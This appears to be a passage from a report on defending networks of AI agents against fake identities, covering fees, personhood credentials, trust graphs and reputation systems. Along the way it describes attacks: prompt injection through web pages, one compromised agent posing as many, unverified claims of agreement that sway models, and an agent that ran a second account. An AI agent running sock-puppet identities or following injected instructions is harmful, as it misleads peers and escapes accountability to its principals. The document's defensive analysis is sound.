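Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, which in their data raises the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a cap gives a large holder a reason to split its stake among several wallets, just as a one-seat limit would in Kleros. The cap would need to be combined with some other way to stop one holder from using multiple wallets.

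Kwon and colleagues define a "Sybil cost" as the extra amount that one owner pays to run several nodes, compared with separate owners running one node each. A flat fee of $200 per identity creates no Sybil cost, because five identities cost $1,000 whether they belong to one party or five. Kwon and colleagues proved that without a Sybil cost, the chance of spreading power evenly depends on how evenly participants' initial resources are spread, and is close to zero when those resources are very unequal. Imposing a Sybil cost requires knowing which identities share an owner, and the researchers knew of no blockchain with open membership that imposed one without relying on a trusted third party.

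### What changes with agents

Running many convincing personas used to take a lot of work. Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, who studied online communities, reporting the claim that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Agents need much less of both. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts the cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities at close to zero, and a single agent can also run more than one identity, as the agent in the AISI incident did with two accounts. Fees and stakes still work, because a copy has to pay the same $200 fee as any other agent, but a network can no longer count on the effort of maintaining a persona as an additional deterrent.

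Tests of computing power are much less informative for language model agents. Many agents are small programs that send text to a model in someone else's data centre, so the computer running the agent is a poor guide to what its principal can afford. An attacker can also rent extra machines for the few minutes that a test lasts. Replacing the computational puzzle with a task that requires a capable model would not help much, since the attacker could pay for more calls to the same model. Both tests measure budgets, which vary enormously between honest principals. A $200 fee is negligible for a bank with a fleet of agents but could exclude a student with one.

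The problem is worse because many agents are short-lived. A principal may start an agent for a single question, shut it down a minute later, and pay $200 for one answer. An attacker can keep five identities for months and use them in 50 votes, paying $20 per vote for all five. An hourly fee would reverse that advantage. But Douceur's argument also requires testing all identities at the same time, and because new agents constantly arrive, the network could do this only by repeatedly testing everyone still present.

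Websites often try to keep out fake accounts with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. These puzzles cannot separate honest agents from fake ones, because both are machines and a puzzle either blocks both or admits both. If a person solves the puzzle for one agent, the same person can solve it again for another.

### Matching the cost to the influence

Costs deter fake identities most effectively when an attacker must pay more to gain more influence. Stake weighting has this property, at least while honest participants hold most of the stake. Gitcoin's *Building Sybil Resistance using Cost of Forgery* describes another rule that has it, which lets a project cap each identity's reward according to the cost of forging one. If a fake identity costs $20 to create and can collect at most $15, the attacker loses at least $5 on each one, however many they create.

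Rewards are easy to cap because each identity collects its own, but a cap on what each identity receives can't protect a majority vote. With the average split in the package example, four fakes can at most force a tie, and a fifth wins the whole $1,000. The network therefore has to raise the fee or reduce the amount that depends on one vote.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) takes a similar approach to payments between agents. Its system is Sybil-tolerant, meaning that it admits fake identities but limits what they can achieve together. Each approved payment uses up part of a limited capacity, so honest agents' exposure cannot exceed the capacity they have extended towards the attacker's part of the network. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, exposure stayed within this limit, and approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

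A charge on new identities does not protect against honest agents that share a model and make the same mistakes, or against captured agents, whose principals have already paid the charge. If captured agents have stakes, their honest principals may lose those stakes.

Open discussion is a particularly difficult case, because a single persistent attacker misled almost half of the honest agents in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Such an attacker needs one identity instead of five, so the fee would have to exceed the full $1,000, and every honest agent would have to pay it to join the discussion.

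## Can every agent be tied to one accountable person or organisation?

A fee applies to honest and fake identities alike. The one alternative Douceur left open is an authority that vouches for identities. If it gave each person or firm exactly one identity, the attacker in the package example would have only one vote, however many agents it ran. "Safe" would win 15% of the time instead of 5%, because the attacker's vote would settle every tie.

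Certification of this kind relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a principal's identity and signs a root credential for that principal. The principal then signs a credential for each agent, stating the agent's key, what it may do and when the permission expires. When the agent sends a message, the recipient's software checks the agent's signature, then the principal's signature on the agent's credential, then the issuer's signature on the root credential. A principal can certify a thousand agents this way, and all their credentials trace back to the same root credential.

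Reid and colleagues list the two halves of this arrangement as separate controls. One allows each human principal at most one root credential, and the other links each agent to its principal in a way that other agents can inspect. Both are needed, because a principal's agents look unrelated without the link, and an attacker can collect several root credentials if there is no limit. With both in place, a reputation system can disregard multiple endorsements that all lead back to one principal. In the GitHub incident, the agent's second account would have led back either to the same principal as its first or to no principal.

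### Proving personhood without giving a name

Proof of personhood is an attempt to enforce the limit without requiring legal names, which would let anyone track a person from one service to another. It shows that a participant is a real person who has not registered before, without necessarily revealing who they are. The term comes from blockchain communities, which wanted voting systems that did not depend on computing power or stake.

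*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for these credentials. The issuer must give each person at most one, and the holder must appear to each service under a separate pseudonym that nobody can link to the others, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

To meet the first requirement, an issuer can check identity documents, take biometric measurements such as iris scans, or rely on existing members to vouch for new ones. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but weaker evidence that they don't already have a credential, since a person with two separate social circles may get one through each. AI tools can fabricate a selfie with a driving licence, whereas a passport with a signed chip shows that its holder once went through an in-person process.

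The second requirement takes some cryptography:

1. At enrolment, the person creates a pair of keys. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones, and only the person knows the secret key.
2. To join a forum, the person supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is "I hold a secret key that matches one of the public keys on this list".
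3. The person's device also computes a number, called a nullifier, from the credential and the forum's name. The same credential and forum always give the same number, so a second application produces one that the forum already has on file.
4. At a shop, the same credential gives a different number. Nobody can work back from either number to the credential.

The forum's operator can therefore enforce a limit of one account per person while knowing nothing about the person. The operator could also choose a higher limit, such as three accounts each.

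The same mechanism could suit a network of agents with no central operator, because the "service" in the calculation can be anything with a name, including a single vote. An agent that asks ten peers about a package could require each answer to come with a nullifier for that question. Two answers with the same nullifier would come from one principal, but the agent couldn't use nullifiers to link that principal's answers across questions. It therefore couldn't recognise a cheat the next time. Keeping each principal's nullifier the same for a year would allow a year-long ban, but it would also link all the answers that principal gave during the year.

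### Counting principals instead of agents

Extending "one credential per person" to "one agent per person" would be a mistake. That limit would forbid a bank's fleet of agents, or one person's separate agents for email and travel, and would do little to stop an attacker who can have one agent post under five names.

The workable rule is to let each principal run as many agents as it likes but give each principal only one vote. If three of a bank's five agents answer "safe" and two answer "unsafe", the network can give the bank's whole vote to "safe" or split it into 0.6 and 0.4. Either way, starting a hundred more agents gives the bank no extra weight. Adler and colleagues describe a similar use of personhood credentials in online auctions, where a buyer might use several personas to submit low offers and make a seller doubt an item's value. A credential could show that the bidders share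 a principal without revealing who it is.

Giving each person or organisation one vote discards some information. A weather company whose 50 agents read 50 separate instruments has more evidence than a person with one thermometer, but their votes count equally. The rule also doesn't protect open discussion, where one persistent attacker can be enough to sway the group.

A common objection is that proofs of personhood do not transfer to agents. They work because each person has only one body, whereas anyone can copy an agent in seconds. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that agents have no biological or legal anchor, and that there is no reliable way to tell one from thousands of structurally identical others. The identity standards for blockchain agents have not solved the problem either. *Toward Web 4.0* considers a cap on the share of votes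 that AI agents may hold in a blockchain organisation, but this would require telling AI voters from human ones, which in turn requires unique, Sybil-resistant identities that no current standard guarantees.

This objection defeats any scheme that tries to certify each agent as a unique individual. Counting by principal avoids it because the person at the root can't be copied, and a copied agent carries a credential from the same root as the original, so it adds nothing to the count.

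The reply does not save the cap on AI votes, however, because a person can verify an account and then hand it to an agent. A valid credential shows that a person is behind the account, but not that a person is typing. This hardly matters for a Sybil defence, because the package vote depends on how many parties have answered, and a person who lets an agent answer still counts as one party.

### Three ways to link an agent to its principal

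In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents have to act as accountable tools of a person or organisation, because AI has no legal standing and the law attributes an agent's actions to its principal. Their system, BAID, links an agent to its owner in three steps. First, the owner stores a biometric template in the agent's configuration, and the agent checks its operator against it. Second, the owner passes an identity check and gets a user record on a blockchain, and each of the owner's agents gets a record that points to it. Third, when the agent meets another agent, it proves cryptographically that it is running the registered program and presents a signed permission from its owner.

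Ordinary keys show that someone holds a secret, but not what software is using it. Proof of which program an agent is running addresses this weakness. It is less useful against captured agents. Malicious instructions hidden in a web page change what the agent reads but not its program, so the proof would probably still pass.

Ramil and colleagues' ABCD framework combines four layers. The first is a fingerprint of the agent's model, and the second compares the agent's behaviour with what that model should produce, to catch an owner who secretly swaps it. The third is a cryptographic identifier, and the fourth is a time-limited delegation from a human principal. Their threat model assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. If so, the first three layers cannot limit the number of identities, and any limit has to come from the human principal.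 The framework relies on existing login systems to identify that person. Many of these let one person open several accounts, so counting each principal only once would require a stricter identity check at login.

Operator attestation is a simpler arrangement. The company that hosts an agent signs a statement that it runs the agent, ideally with a code for the customer behind it. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can already issue credentials to their own agents, and that agents can identify themselves in web requests through schemes such as Web Bot Auth. But agents that people host themselves have no platform to issue them credentials, and a platform has no incentive to certify agents it doesn't control. An attacker with accounts at five platforms would look like five customers unless the platforms compared records.

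| Design | Who vouches for the principal | What an agent can show | What limits one party's identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential with delegation | Any issuer the network trusts | A real person stands behind it | One credential per person from each issuer |
| Binding Agent ID | An institution that checks identity | Its owner's record, its program and its permissions | The strictness of the identity check |
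| ABCD framework | Existing login systems | Its model, behaviour, key and delegation | The strictness of the login |
| Operator attestation | The hosting company | Which company runs it | The company's rules on accounts |

The designs establish very different things about the agent, but all of them depend on the check in the last column. Proving exactly which program is running doesn't make a count more reliable if the owner can enrol five times.

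### Rented credentials and shell companies

An attacker who cannot obtain a second credential can use someone else's. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify themselves and hand the account to a bot, if a service doesn't limit how often a credential can be used. Similarly, bots already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each.

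With a limit in place, the rental price of credentials deters the attacker as the fee did in the previous section. Suppose the attacker has one credential, stands to gain $1,000 and must rent the others before anyone answers. The attack then loses money on average if credentials rent for more than about $117 each, close to the break-even fee of $115. The main advantage of certification over a fee is that the ten honest peers don't pay this price, because each uses a credential they already have.

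It is uncertain whether credentials would rent for that much. Adler and colleagues argue that limiting each person to one makes credentials scarce, and that people will hesitate to part with the only one they can get. The privacy protections weaken this argument because a ban from one service does not carry over to another. Someone who never uses agent networks therefore loses little by verifying a stranger's agent there. Short expiry dates help by forcing the attacker to pay rent again. A biometric check like BAID's can stop a thief, but a willing lender can complete the check for the renter.

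A holder could also get a second credential by reporting the first one lost. If the issuer keeps no record of who holds which credential, it cannot cancel the old one, so the holder could use both. Storing that record solves this but reduces privacy somewhat. A short expiry period at least limits how long the extra credential works.

Organisations need a different basis for identity, since a personhood credential covers only human beings. If every registered company received a credential, an attacker could buy an identity for the cost of registration. At $100 each, five shell companies would cost $500, enough to swing a $1,000 vote with the average split, and the attacker could reuse them in the next vote. To prevent this, the network would have to identify the people who own or control each company and count companies with the same owner as one. A bank with five genuine subsidiaries would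 therefore also count as one. This requires reliable ownership records, and an attacker can still pay someone to pose as an owner, just as they can rent a person's credential.

### Issuers, borders and privacy

An issuer can break its own limit by creating credentials for people who do not exist, and the privacy protections would make these hard to distinguish from real ones. It can also refuse people. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and about 850 million people have no official identification, according to Adler and colleagues. Some proof-of-personhood systems have their own cryptocurrency, which gives the issuer a financial interest in whom it enrols. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and, above all, several competing issuers.

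Competition between issuers loosens the limit, however, because one person can hold a credential from each. If a network accepts three issuers, an attacker with one accomplice would have six credentials in the package vote, enough to overturn the average split. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could check with each other whether someone has already used it. A network could also choose issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

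Nobody has the authority to tie every agent to an accountable person or organisation across borders. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates behind secure websites and became almost universal. No organisation has the standing or funding to do the same for agents. Credentials are also difficult to cancel when no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check them. Current systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents.

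Agents are easier to tie to an accountable person or organisation where a group of organisations has agreed on common rules, as in a private marketplace. The members can require every agent to have a principal that any counterparty can verify, and can exclude agents that don't. Participation is voluntary in an open network, but Adler and colleagues still expect some pressure to join, because principals with nothing to hide have a reason to show their credentials, which makes agents without credentials look suspicious. That pressure would also fall on honest people who cannot get a credential.

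Privacy conflicts most directly with accountability. A pseudonym is enough for a network to tell when two agents share a principal, which is all that counting requires, and it is enough to suspend someone. But a person who suffers a loss and wants to sue needs a name, which a personhood credential does not provide. BAID offers less privacy. Its identity check conceals the owner's personal details, but anyone can search the links between owners and agents. If one agent reveals its owner, the owner's whole fleet is exposed on a ledger designed to be permanent. A company might reasonably not want competitors to see every purchasing agent it runs.

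### Reported agreement is not agreement

Principal counting also fails if one agent can speak for others. Suppose an agent asks a peer about the package and the peer replies, "It is safe, and four other agents have checked it and agree". A valid signature on the reply proves only that this peer wrote it, not that the other four agents exist. The network should count the reply as one answer from one principal until four more answers arrive with their own signatures.

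Language models are poorly placed to tell a genuine message from another agent apart from a description of one by reading, because both are text in the prompt. The wording test by Kumarappan and Mujoo showed that a one-line claim of agreement can sway a model. Researchers have also shown that one compromised agent can pass for many when a system does not verify who sent each message. The software around the model therefore has to check the signatures, group the answers by principal and pass on the result, for instance "five signed answers from three principals". It should do this before the model sees any of the text.

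Each signature should cover the question and the time as well as the answer. Otherwise, someone could pass off a peer's signed "safe" for last month's version of the package as a verdict on today's. If the answers come with nullifiers, the proof has to cover the answer too, so that nobody can attach a genuine proof to a different answer.

Signatures do not show whether any messages were withheld. An intermediary that collects ten signed answers can forward the three "safe" answers and drop the seven "unsafe" ones, and every message that arrives will be authentic. The receiving agent can guard against this by keeping its own list of the peers it asked and treating three answers out of ten as an incomplete vote. A signature also does not make a statement true. As Reid and colleagues say of signed activity logs, it records that the signer has committed to the contents, which is useful mainly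 because the signer cannot later deny it.

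## Can a graph of who trusts whom limit what fake agents achieve?

A network without a trusted issuer can still use its members' existing relationships. Douceur objected to vouching because a few accepted attackers could vouch for any number of fakes. A trust graph, whose links record which participants trust which others, addresses this objection by limiting how much trust can pass through each link.

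In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, A and C are honest agents, and B is an attacker with four fake identities. Two links lead from the honest agents to B's group, each with a capacity of 10, say $10 of payments. Any money going from the honest agents to B's group has to cross one of these links, so the total can't exceed $20.

| What the attacker does | Most that can reach the attacker's side |
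|---|---|
| Starts with two $10 links | $20 |
| Adds 10,000 fake identities | $20 |
| Raises the links among the fakes to $1,000 each | $20 |
| Gets one more $10 link from an honest agent | $30 |

Attack edges are the links between honest participants and the attacker's identities. Together they form a cut, which is a set of links that separates one part of a graph from another. The flow between two parts can't exceed the capacity of any cut between them. An attacker can freely create more fake identities, but they are all behind the same cut, so adding them doesn't raise this limit.

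The limit also applies to votes, which travel the other way, from the voters to the agent that counts them. Suppose each link in the package example carries one vote, the attacker has two attack edges, and the graph has room for all ten honest votes. Only two fake votes get through, whether the attacker runs five fakes or five thousand, so the average result is seven to five for "unsafe". Because the honest answers vary, "unsafe" wins 65% of the time, "safe" wins 15% and the other 20% are ties.

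The shape of the graph does not reveal which side of a cut is honest. Yu points out in the 2011 survey *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that the attacker could build a mirror image of the honest side. These methods therefore start from a participant that the user already trusts, often the user's own identity. Reputation rules that treat all identities alike have no such starting point, and a theorem shows that they cannot be Sybil-proof.

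### Admitting identities by random walks

One family of methods uses random walks on the graph to decide which identities to accept. A random walk starts at one participant and follows a randomly chosen link at each step. If there are few attack edges, a short walk from an honest participant rarely crosses one. With n honest participants and g attack edges, a walk of w steps from a random honest participant crosses an attack edge with probability at most gw/n. For a million honest participants, 10,000 attack edges and ten steps, this probability is at most 10%.

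The walk also has to be long enough to reach the rest of the honest network. A graph's mixing time is the number of steps after which a walk's position barely depends on where it started. In a fast-mixing graph, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants, so 10 to 20 steps may be enough for a million participants.

SybilGuard, the first of these methods, gives each participant one long route of roughly √n log n steps and accepts a newcomer whose route meets the verifier's. Unlike in an ordinary random walk, each participant pairs its incoming and outgoing links at random in advance, so two routes that arrive over the same link stay together afterward. All routes an attacker sends across one attack edge therefore merge, which leaves few places to register fakes. In a simulated network of a million honest participants, SybilGuard still accepted nearly 2,000 fakes per attack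 edge, and above about 15,000 attack edges it set no limit.

Its successor uses many short routes instead. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues describe it in *SybilLimit* (2008):

1. Each participant sends its public key along about √m routes of about log n steps, where m is the number of links among honest participants. Each route uses a new set of random pairings.
2. The participant at the end of a route records the key under the last link that the route crossed.
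3. The verifier traces about √m routes of its own. It accepts a newcomer if they share a last link and the newcomer's key is on record there.
4. The verifier also limits how many newcomers it accepts through each of its last links, because some of its own routes may have strayed into the attacker's side.

Two honest participants usually share a last link because two random sets of about √m links, drawn from the same m links, are likely to overlap. For the same reason, at least two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

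Each attack edge gives the attacker at most w last links on the honest side per set of pairings, where w is the length of a route. With g attack edges and √m sets, the attacker can register keys in up to gw√m places. Each place matches a given last link of the verifier with probability about 1/m, and the verifier has √m last links, so the expected number of matches is about gw√m × √m/m, or gw. This allows about w fakes per attack edge, and w grows with log n.

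In the simulation with a million honest participants, SybilLimit accepted about ten fakes per attack edge. The attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges for fakes to outnumber honest participants, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also prove that methods based on mixing time alone must accept at least a constant number of fakes per attack edge, so SybilLimit is within a factor of log n of the best possible result.

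The guarantee requires the honest part of the graph to mix fast and the number of attack edges to stay well below n/log n. It also excludes a small fraction of honest verifiers, mostly those close to attack edges. If nine of a verifier's ten neighbours are fake, for example, most of its random walks will end among fakes.

SybilRank adapts the idea for a social network's operator, who can see the whole graph. It places a fixed amount of trust on accounts known to be honest and spreads it along the links for about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts, stopping before much of it leaks across the attack edges to fake accounts. It then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of links, so staff can examine the lowest-ranked first.

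### Limiting votes and payments

Other methods treat the graph as a set of pipes with limited capacity. Advogato, a website where free software developers certified one another, used an early method of this kind. Trust flowed outwards from a few chosen accounts, and the site accepted the members it reached. Each account's capacity shrank with its distance from the chosen accounts. The number of fakes the site accepted depended on the capacity of the honest members who had certified them.

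SumUp applies the same idea to votes on online content. It accepts all votes from an "envelope" of participants around the vote collector, and one vote per link from outside the envelope. According to Yu, if only a small fraction of honest participants vote, SumUp collects most of their votes and little more than one fake vote per attack edge. But fake participants inside the envelope can cast many votes.

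Bazaar limits fraud in online marketplaces. When a buyer makes a purchase, it temporarily reserves capacity on the paths between buyer and seller, and removes that capacity permanently if the buyer reports fraud. A related system, Ostra, reduces the quota on every link along a message's path if the recipient marks the message as spam. In both systems, misbehaviour uses up the attack edges that made it possible, and creating new identities does not replace them.

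In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues divide these defenses into Sybil detection and Sybil tolerance. SybilLimit, a detection scheme, tries to keep most fakes out, while Bazaar, a tolerance scheme, only limits the harm they can do together. Tolerance suits agents better in one respect, because a principal may have good reasons to run several identities.

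### Tests on real social networks

In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim checked whether real networks mix as fast as these methods assume. They calculated the minimum number of steps a walk from the worst starting point needs to get reasonably close to its long-run distribution. Some smaller graphs, including networks of physics co-authors and Enron email contacts, needed 200 to 400 steps, and the blogging site LiveJournal needed about 1,500 to 2,500. The experiments in the SybilLimit paper had used walks of 10 to 15 steps.

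If walks need 300 steps instead of ten, the number of fakes per attack edge rises from about ten to about 300. In a network of a million, the number of attack edges the method can tolerate falls from about 100,000 to about 3,300. Walks from most starting points mixed faster than the worst case, but in most of the graphs they still took longer than SybilLimit's designers had assumed.

The designers had also removed participants with fewer than five links before their tests. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to a graph of computer science co-authors, mixing improved considerably, but the graph shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497.

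Slow mixing often comes from communities, which are groups with many links inside and few links out. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a similar method called SybilInfer. All four ranked participants in the trusted participant's community above everyone else. A standard algorithm for finding communities detected fakes about as well as these specialised methods.

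An honest stranger in another community can therefore look just like a fake. Viswanath and colleagues attached fakes to eight real networks and measured how often each method ranked a random fake below a random honest participant. Accuracy fell toward chance as the communities got stronger, with a correlation of −0.81. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the methods ranked fakes above honest people more often than not when the attacker placed its links close to the trusted participant.

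The fake accounts in those experiments were artificial, but *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), by Yang, Wilson and colleagues, studied about 660,000 real ones that the Chinese social network Renren had caught. About 80% had no link to any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes with 134,941 links among them, but it also had 9.8 million links to normal users, or about 155 per fake. The links between fakes seemed accidental, since software for running fake accounts looks for popular users to befriend and some of those it found were probably other fakes.

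A method that accepts ten fakes per attack edge cannot stop fakes that have 155 attack edges each. The fakes got these links by sending friend requests. In a sample of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 normal accounts, users accepted 26% of requests from fakes and 79% of those from normal accounts. Even at the lower rate, an automated account can gain many links by continuing to send requests.

### The defenders' replies

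Shortly before the Renren study appeared, Yu, one of SybilLimit's designers, warned that ordinary online friendships were too weak for this purpose. In SybilLimit, two people joined by a link are supposed to exchange a secret key outside the system, which a stranger with an attractive photo would find much harder to arrange than an online friendship. Yu suggests that a network could also infer strong ties from behaviour such as video calls or regular personal chats.

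Yu argues that the methods' guarantees weaken gradually as mixing slows, with no threshold at which the methods suddenly fail. Mixing time also describes walks from the worst starting point in the graph, whereas SybilLimit may only need walks to mix well within a large core. But some social networks have only about half of their members in the core, and those outside it might then not gain acceptance.

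Yu argues that real users could meet the five-link minimum. Someone with fewer links could still adopt the judgements of one regular member they trust, but other members would not count their vote. Excluding those votes may be acceptable for a backup service, but it is a more serious drawback for a group that wants every honest member's opinion.

Yu argues that a targeted attack with a fixed number of links can surround one participant, but not everyone. The rest remain safe as long as each makes its own judgements. But if a platform gives all its agents the same few trusted starting points, an attacker only has to get close to those.

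Even with these replies, the two main assumptions conflict. Requiring strong personal ties makes attack edges hard to create, but Mohaisen and colleagues found that graphs built on real acquaintance often mix slowly. Looser networks may mix faster, but attackers can join them as easily as the Renren fakes did. Flow methods don't remove this conflict. Their limits on attackers still hold on a graph with many communities, but they may reject honest votes and payments because too little capacity connects the communities.

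### What would count as a costly link between agents?

Agents have no childhood friends or colleagues, so their trust links have to come from somewhere else. Several kinds of link are possible, with different costs for an attacker:

| How the link arises | What the attacker must provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a request from another agent | A persuasive message | Messages are almost free, and one may work on many agents |
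| Two principals who know each other exchange keys | A real relationship | Few links, probably in separate communities |
| Two companies sign a contract | A legal identity and a negotiation | Shell companies, and few links |
| One agent pays another and is satisfied | A service worth paying for | The attacker may earn trust first and cheat later |

None of the social network studies tested how readily language model agents grant trust links. The conformity experiments give reason for concern, since an unverified claim that peers were safety-audited increased those peers' influence. If agents accepted only 5% of requests from fakes, far less than Renren's users did, an attacker who sent 1,000 requests would get 50 attack edges. At SybilLimit's rate of ten accepted fakes per edge, that is enough for about 500 fakes. A message that persuades one agent may also persuade most others that run the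 same model.

A safer design would let the model recommend a link but leave the decision to its principal, or to software that checks for a signed contract or a completed payment. The graph would have fewer links and grow more slowly, but if agents can create trust links themselves, the limit on links to fake agents is only as strong as the agents' resistance to persuasion.

A captured agent is a separate problem because its links already exist. Yu and colleagues count a compromised participant as a fake, so all its links to honest participants become attack edges. An attacker who captures an agent with 50 trusted partners gets 50 attack edges without creating any identities, so well-connected agents need the most protection.

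An agent that exists for only a minute has no time to earn trust. Linking principals instead of agents would solve this, and a principal's agents could then share its capacity.

### AgentValve

AgentValve, the payment system by Zhang and colleagues, uses paid work as its costly link. It builds on Bazaar but has no central marketplace operator. A program on a blockchain, which anyone can inspect, records every link's capacity.

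Suppose agent E wants to pay agent C $5. E has no direct link to C, but E trusts B and B trusts C. Software outside the blockchain finds this path, and a program on the blockchain checks that both links have at least $5 available. It transfers the money and reserves $5 on each link in a single step, so no other payment can use that capacity in the meantime.

If E gives positive feedback, the program releases both reservations and adds $5 of capacity to a direct link from E to C. Neutral feedback releases the reservations without adding capacity. Negative feedback permanently removes the $5 from both links. If E gives no feedback before the deadline, the program treats the silence as neutral feedback.

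At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of the attack edges, counting both unresolved payments and any new ones the program would approve. This limit requires reservations, because without them ten buyers could rely on the same $10 link at once and lose $100 between them.

New agents have no links, so the system starts from a set of "TrustRoots", participants that it assumes to be honest. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of capacity from a TrustRoot, within a preset budget. A $10 fee lets an attacker steal at most $10, even if they split it among ten fake sellers. A new buyer can make a first payment through a TrustRoot. The guarantee fails if an attacker controls a TrustRoot.

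Dishonest buyers can also destroy capacity between honest agents by paying for good work and then giving negative feedback. But attackers have to pay honest sellers to get capacity into the honest part of the graph, and AgentValve limits the length of each path. If paths have at most ten links, each dollar attackers pay honest agents can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested up to 10,000 fakes on a graph of 1,055 owners of registered agents, with 1,628 links drawn from Ethereum transfers between January and August 2026. They added the fakes to each of five parts of the graph. Under two rules based on total feedback, exposure grew in proportion to the number of fakes, but under AgentValve it stayed the same. The test shows that the program's accounting is correct. Because the capacity of the attack edges was fixed, the test provides no evidence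 about how many links an attacker could get from real agents.

A payment over a single direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. A path of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56, with feedback extra. Most payments may be at the cheap end, since 87% of the transfers in the data were between pairs that had dealt with each other before.

Many honest payments would fail in such a sparse network. In a sample of 100 requests, 44 needed more capacity than the graph could provide by any route, and only 50 were approved even under the most generous limits on paths. In a simulated network with 8,192 participants and many more links, every request was approved under the same limits. The real graph also depended heavily on a few connections. Removing its most central link disconnected almost 12% of the pairs that could previously reach each other.

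The limit covers the risk at one moment and does not cap losses over time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Positive feedback raises the limit, sometimes quickly. Suppose an honest buyer with a $10 link to a seller pays $10 and is satisfied, so the link grows to $20. If the buyer then uses the link's full capacity each time, it reaches $320 after five payments totalling $310. The seller has earned $310 from honest work and can now disappear with the next $320. A seller that can persuade the buyer's agent that worthless work is good doesn't need to do any honest work.

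Slow discovery of fraud is another open problem. If the buyer notices only after the deadline, the program has already restored the capacity, and the seller can cheat again. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up honest capacity for longer. A malicious buyer can also block a path by withholding feedback until the deadline and then reserving the path again. Refunds are also a problem, because the capacity created by a payment remains after the seller returns the money.

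### From money at risk to influence over belief

A limit on payments works because a dollar can only be in one place, so each dollar the attacker takes from an honest agent has to cross an attack edge. But a claim can cross once and then spread among honest agents without using any more of the attacker's capacity.

The payment limit also works fairly well for a vote or a count of reports. If two attack edges carry one fake "safe" report each, the odds that the package is unsafe fall from about 30 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, and further fakes make no difference. But if two honest agents read the fake reports and switch from "unsafe" to "safe" before giving their own, the count becomes seven to five for "safe". The odds are then about 5.4 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer, although nothing more has crossed an attack edge.

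A network can reduce this effect by collecting answers before the agents see one another's. In a continuing discussion, it would have to count each repeated claim against the link through which it first arrived, which requires a record of the claim's origin. It would also need a way to identify false claims. Bazaar can remove capacity when a buyer reports fraud, but an agent that believes a false claim has no reason to report it.

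The capacity limit must also apply before the model reads anything. Software can give a report a weight of one tenth when it counts votes, but a model that reads the full text may give it more. Ostra's approach of limiting messages fits better here, but the limit might have to be very strict. In the discussion experiment by Huang and colleagues, even a quota of four messages per attacker would have taken effect too late to prevent most of the damage.

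## Can reputation work when the attacker controls several identities?

A trust graph limits how much can pass from honest participants to fakes. A reputation system uses much the same data to produce a score that strangers can look up before they deal with someone. The simplest score is a sum, such as eBay's, which added up the ratings a member had received over the previous six months. Five fake customers could therefore raise a seller's score as much as five real ones.

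In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed giving more weight to ratings from participants with good reputations. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers answered almost any request with a fake or broken file.

### How EigenTrust builds a score

1. Each peer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones.
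2. It replaces negative results with zero and divides the rest by their total, so the trust it gives out always adds up to 1. Otherwise a malicious peer could award its friends a million points each.
3. The network gives every peer a share of trust, and each peer passes its share on in the proportions from step 2. The network repeats this until the shares stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulation with 1,000 peers.

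The final shares are the reputation scores. Each peer's share also equals the fraction of time a visitor would spend there if it kept moving between peers and chose each move according to the current peer's trust.

A group of colluding peers that trust only each other would trap this visitor. EigenTrust therefore has a list of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and at each step the visitor jumps back to one of them with probability *a*. If C is the table of trust proportions, t the list of scores and p the distribution over pre-trusted peers, each round computes

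t(new) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(old) + a p.

Suppose *a* is 20% and P is the only pre-trusted peer. P has made seven good downloads from A, two from B and one from X, the attacker. A and B have downloaded only from P. X has downloaded nothing, so EigenTrust passes X's trust to P by default. X then adds one fake identity, Y, and X and Y report good downloads only from each other.

| Peer | Score before the fake | Score after the fake |
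|---|---|---|
| P (pre-trusted) | 55.6% | 47.2% |
| A | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| B | 8.9% | 7.5% |
| X (attacker) | 4.4% | 10.5% |
| Y (fake) | none | 8.4% |

X started with half of B's score and now ranks above B. Y also ranks above B, though it has never given anyone a file. But another 99 fakes would add nothing to the attacker's total of 18.9%, because all the trust that reaches the group still comes from P's one good download. Without the jumps back to P, the group would eventually absorb all the trust in the network.

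Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of peers belonged to a malicious collective. That result depends on having pre-trusted peers, all of them outside the collective.

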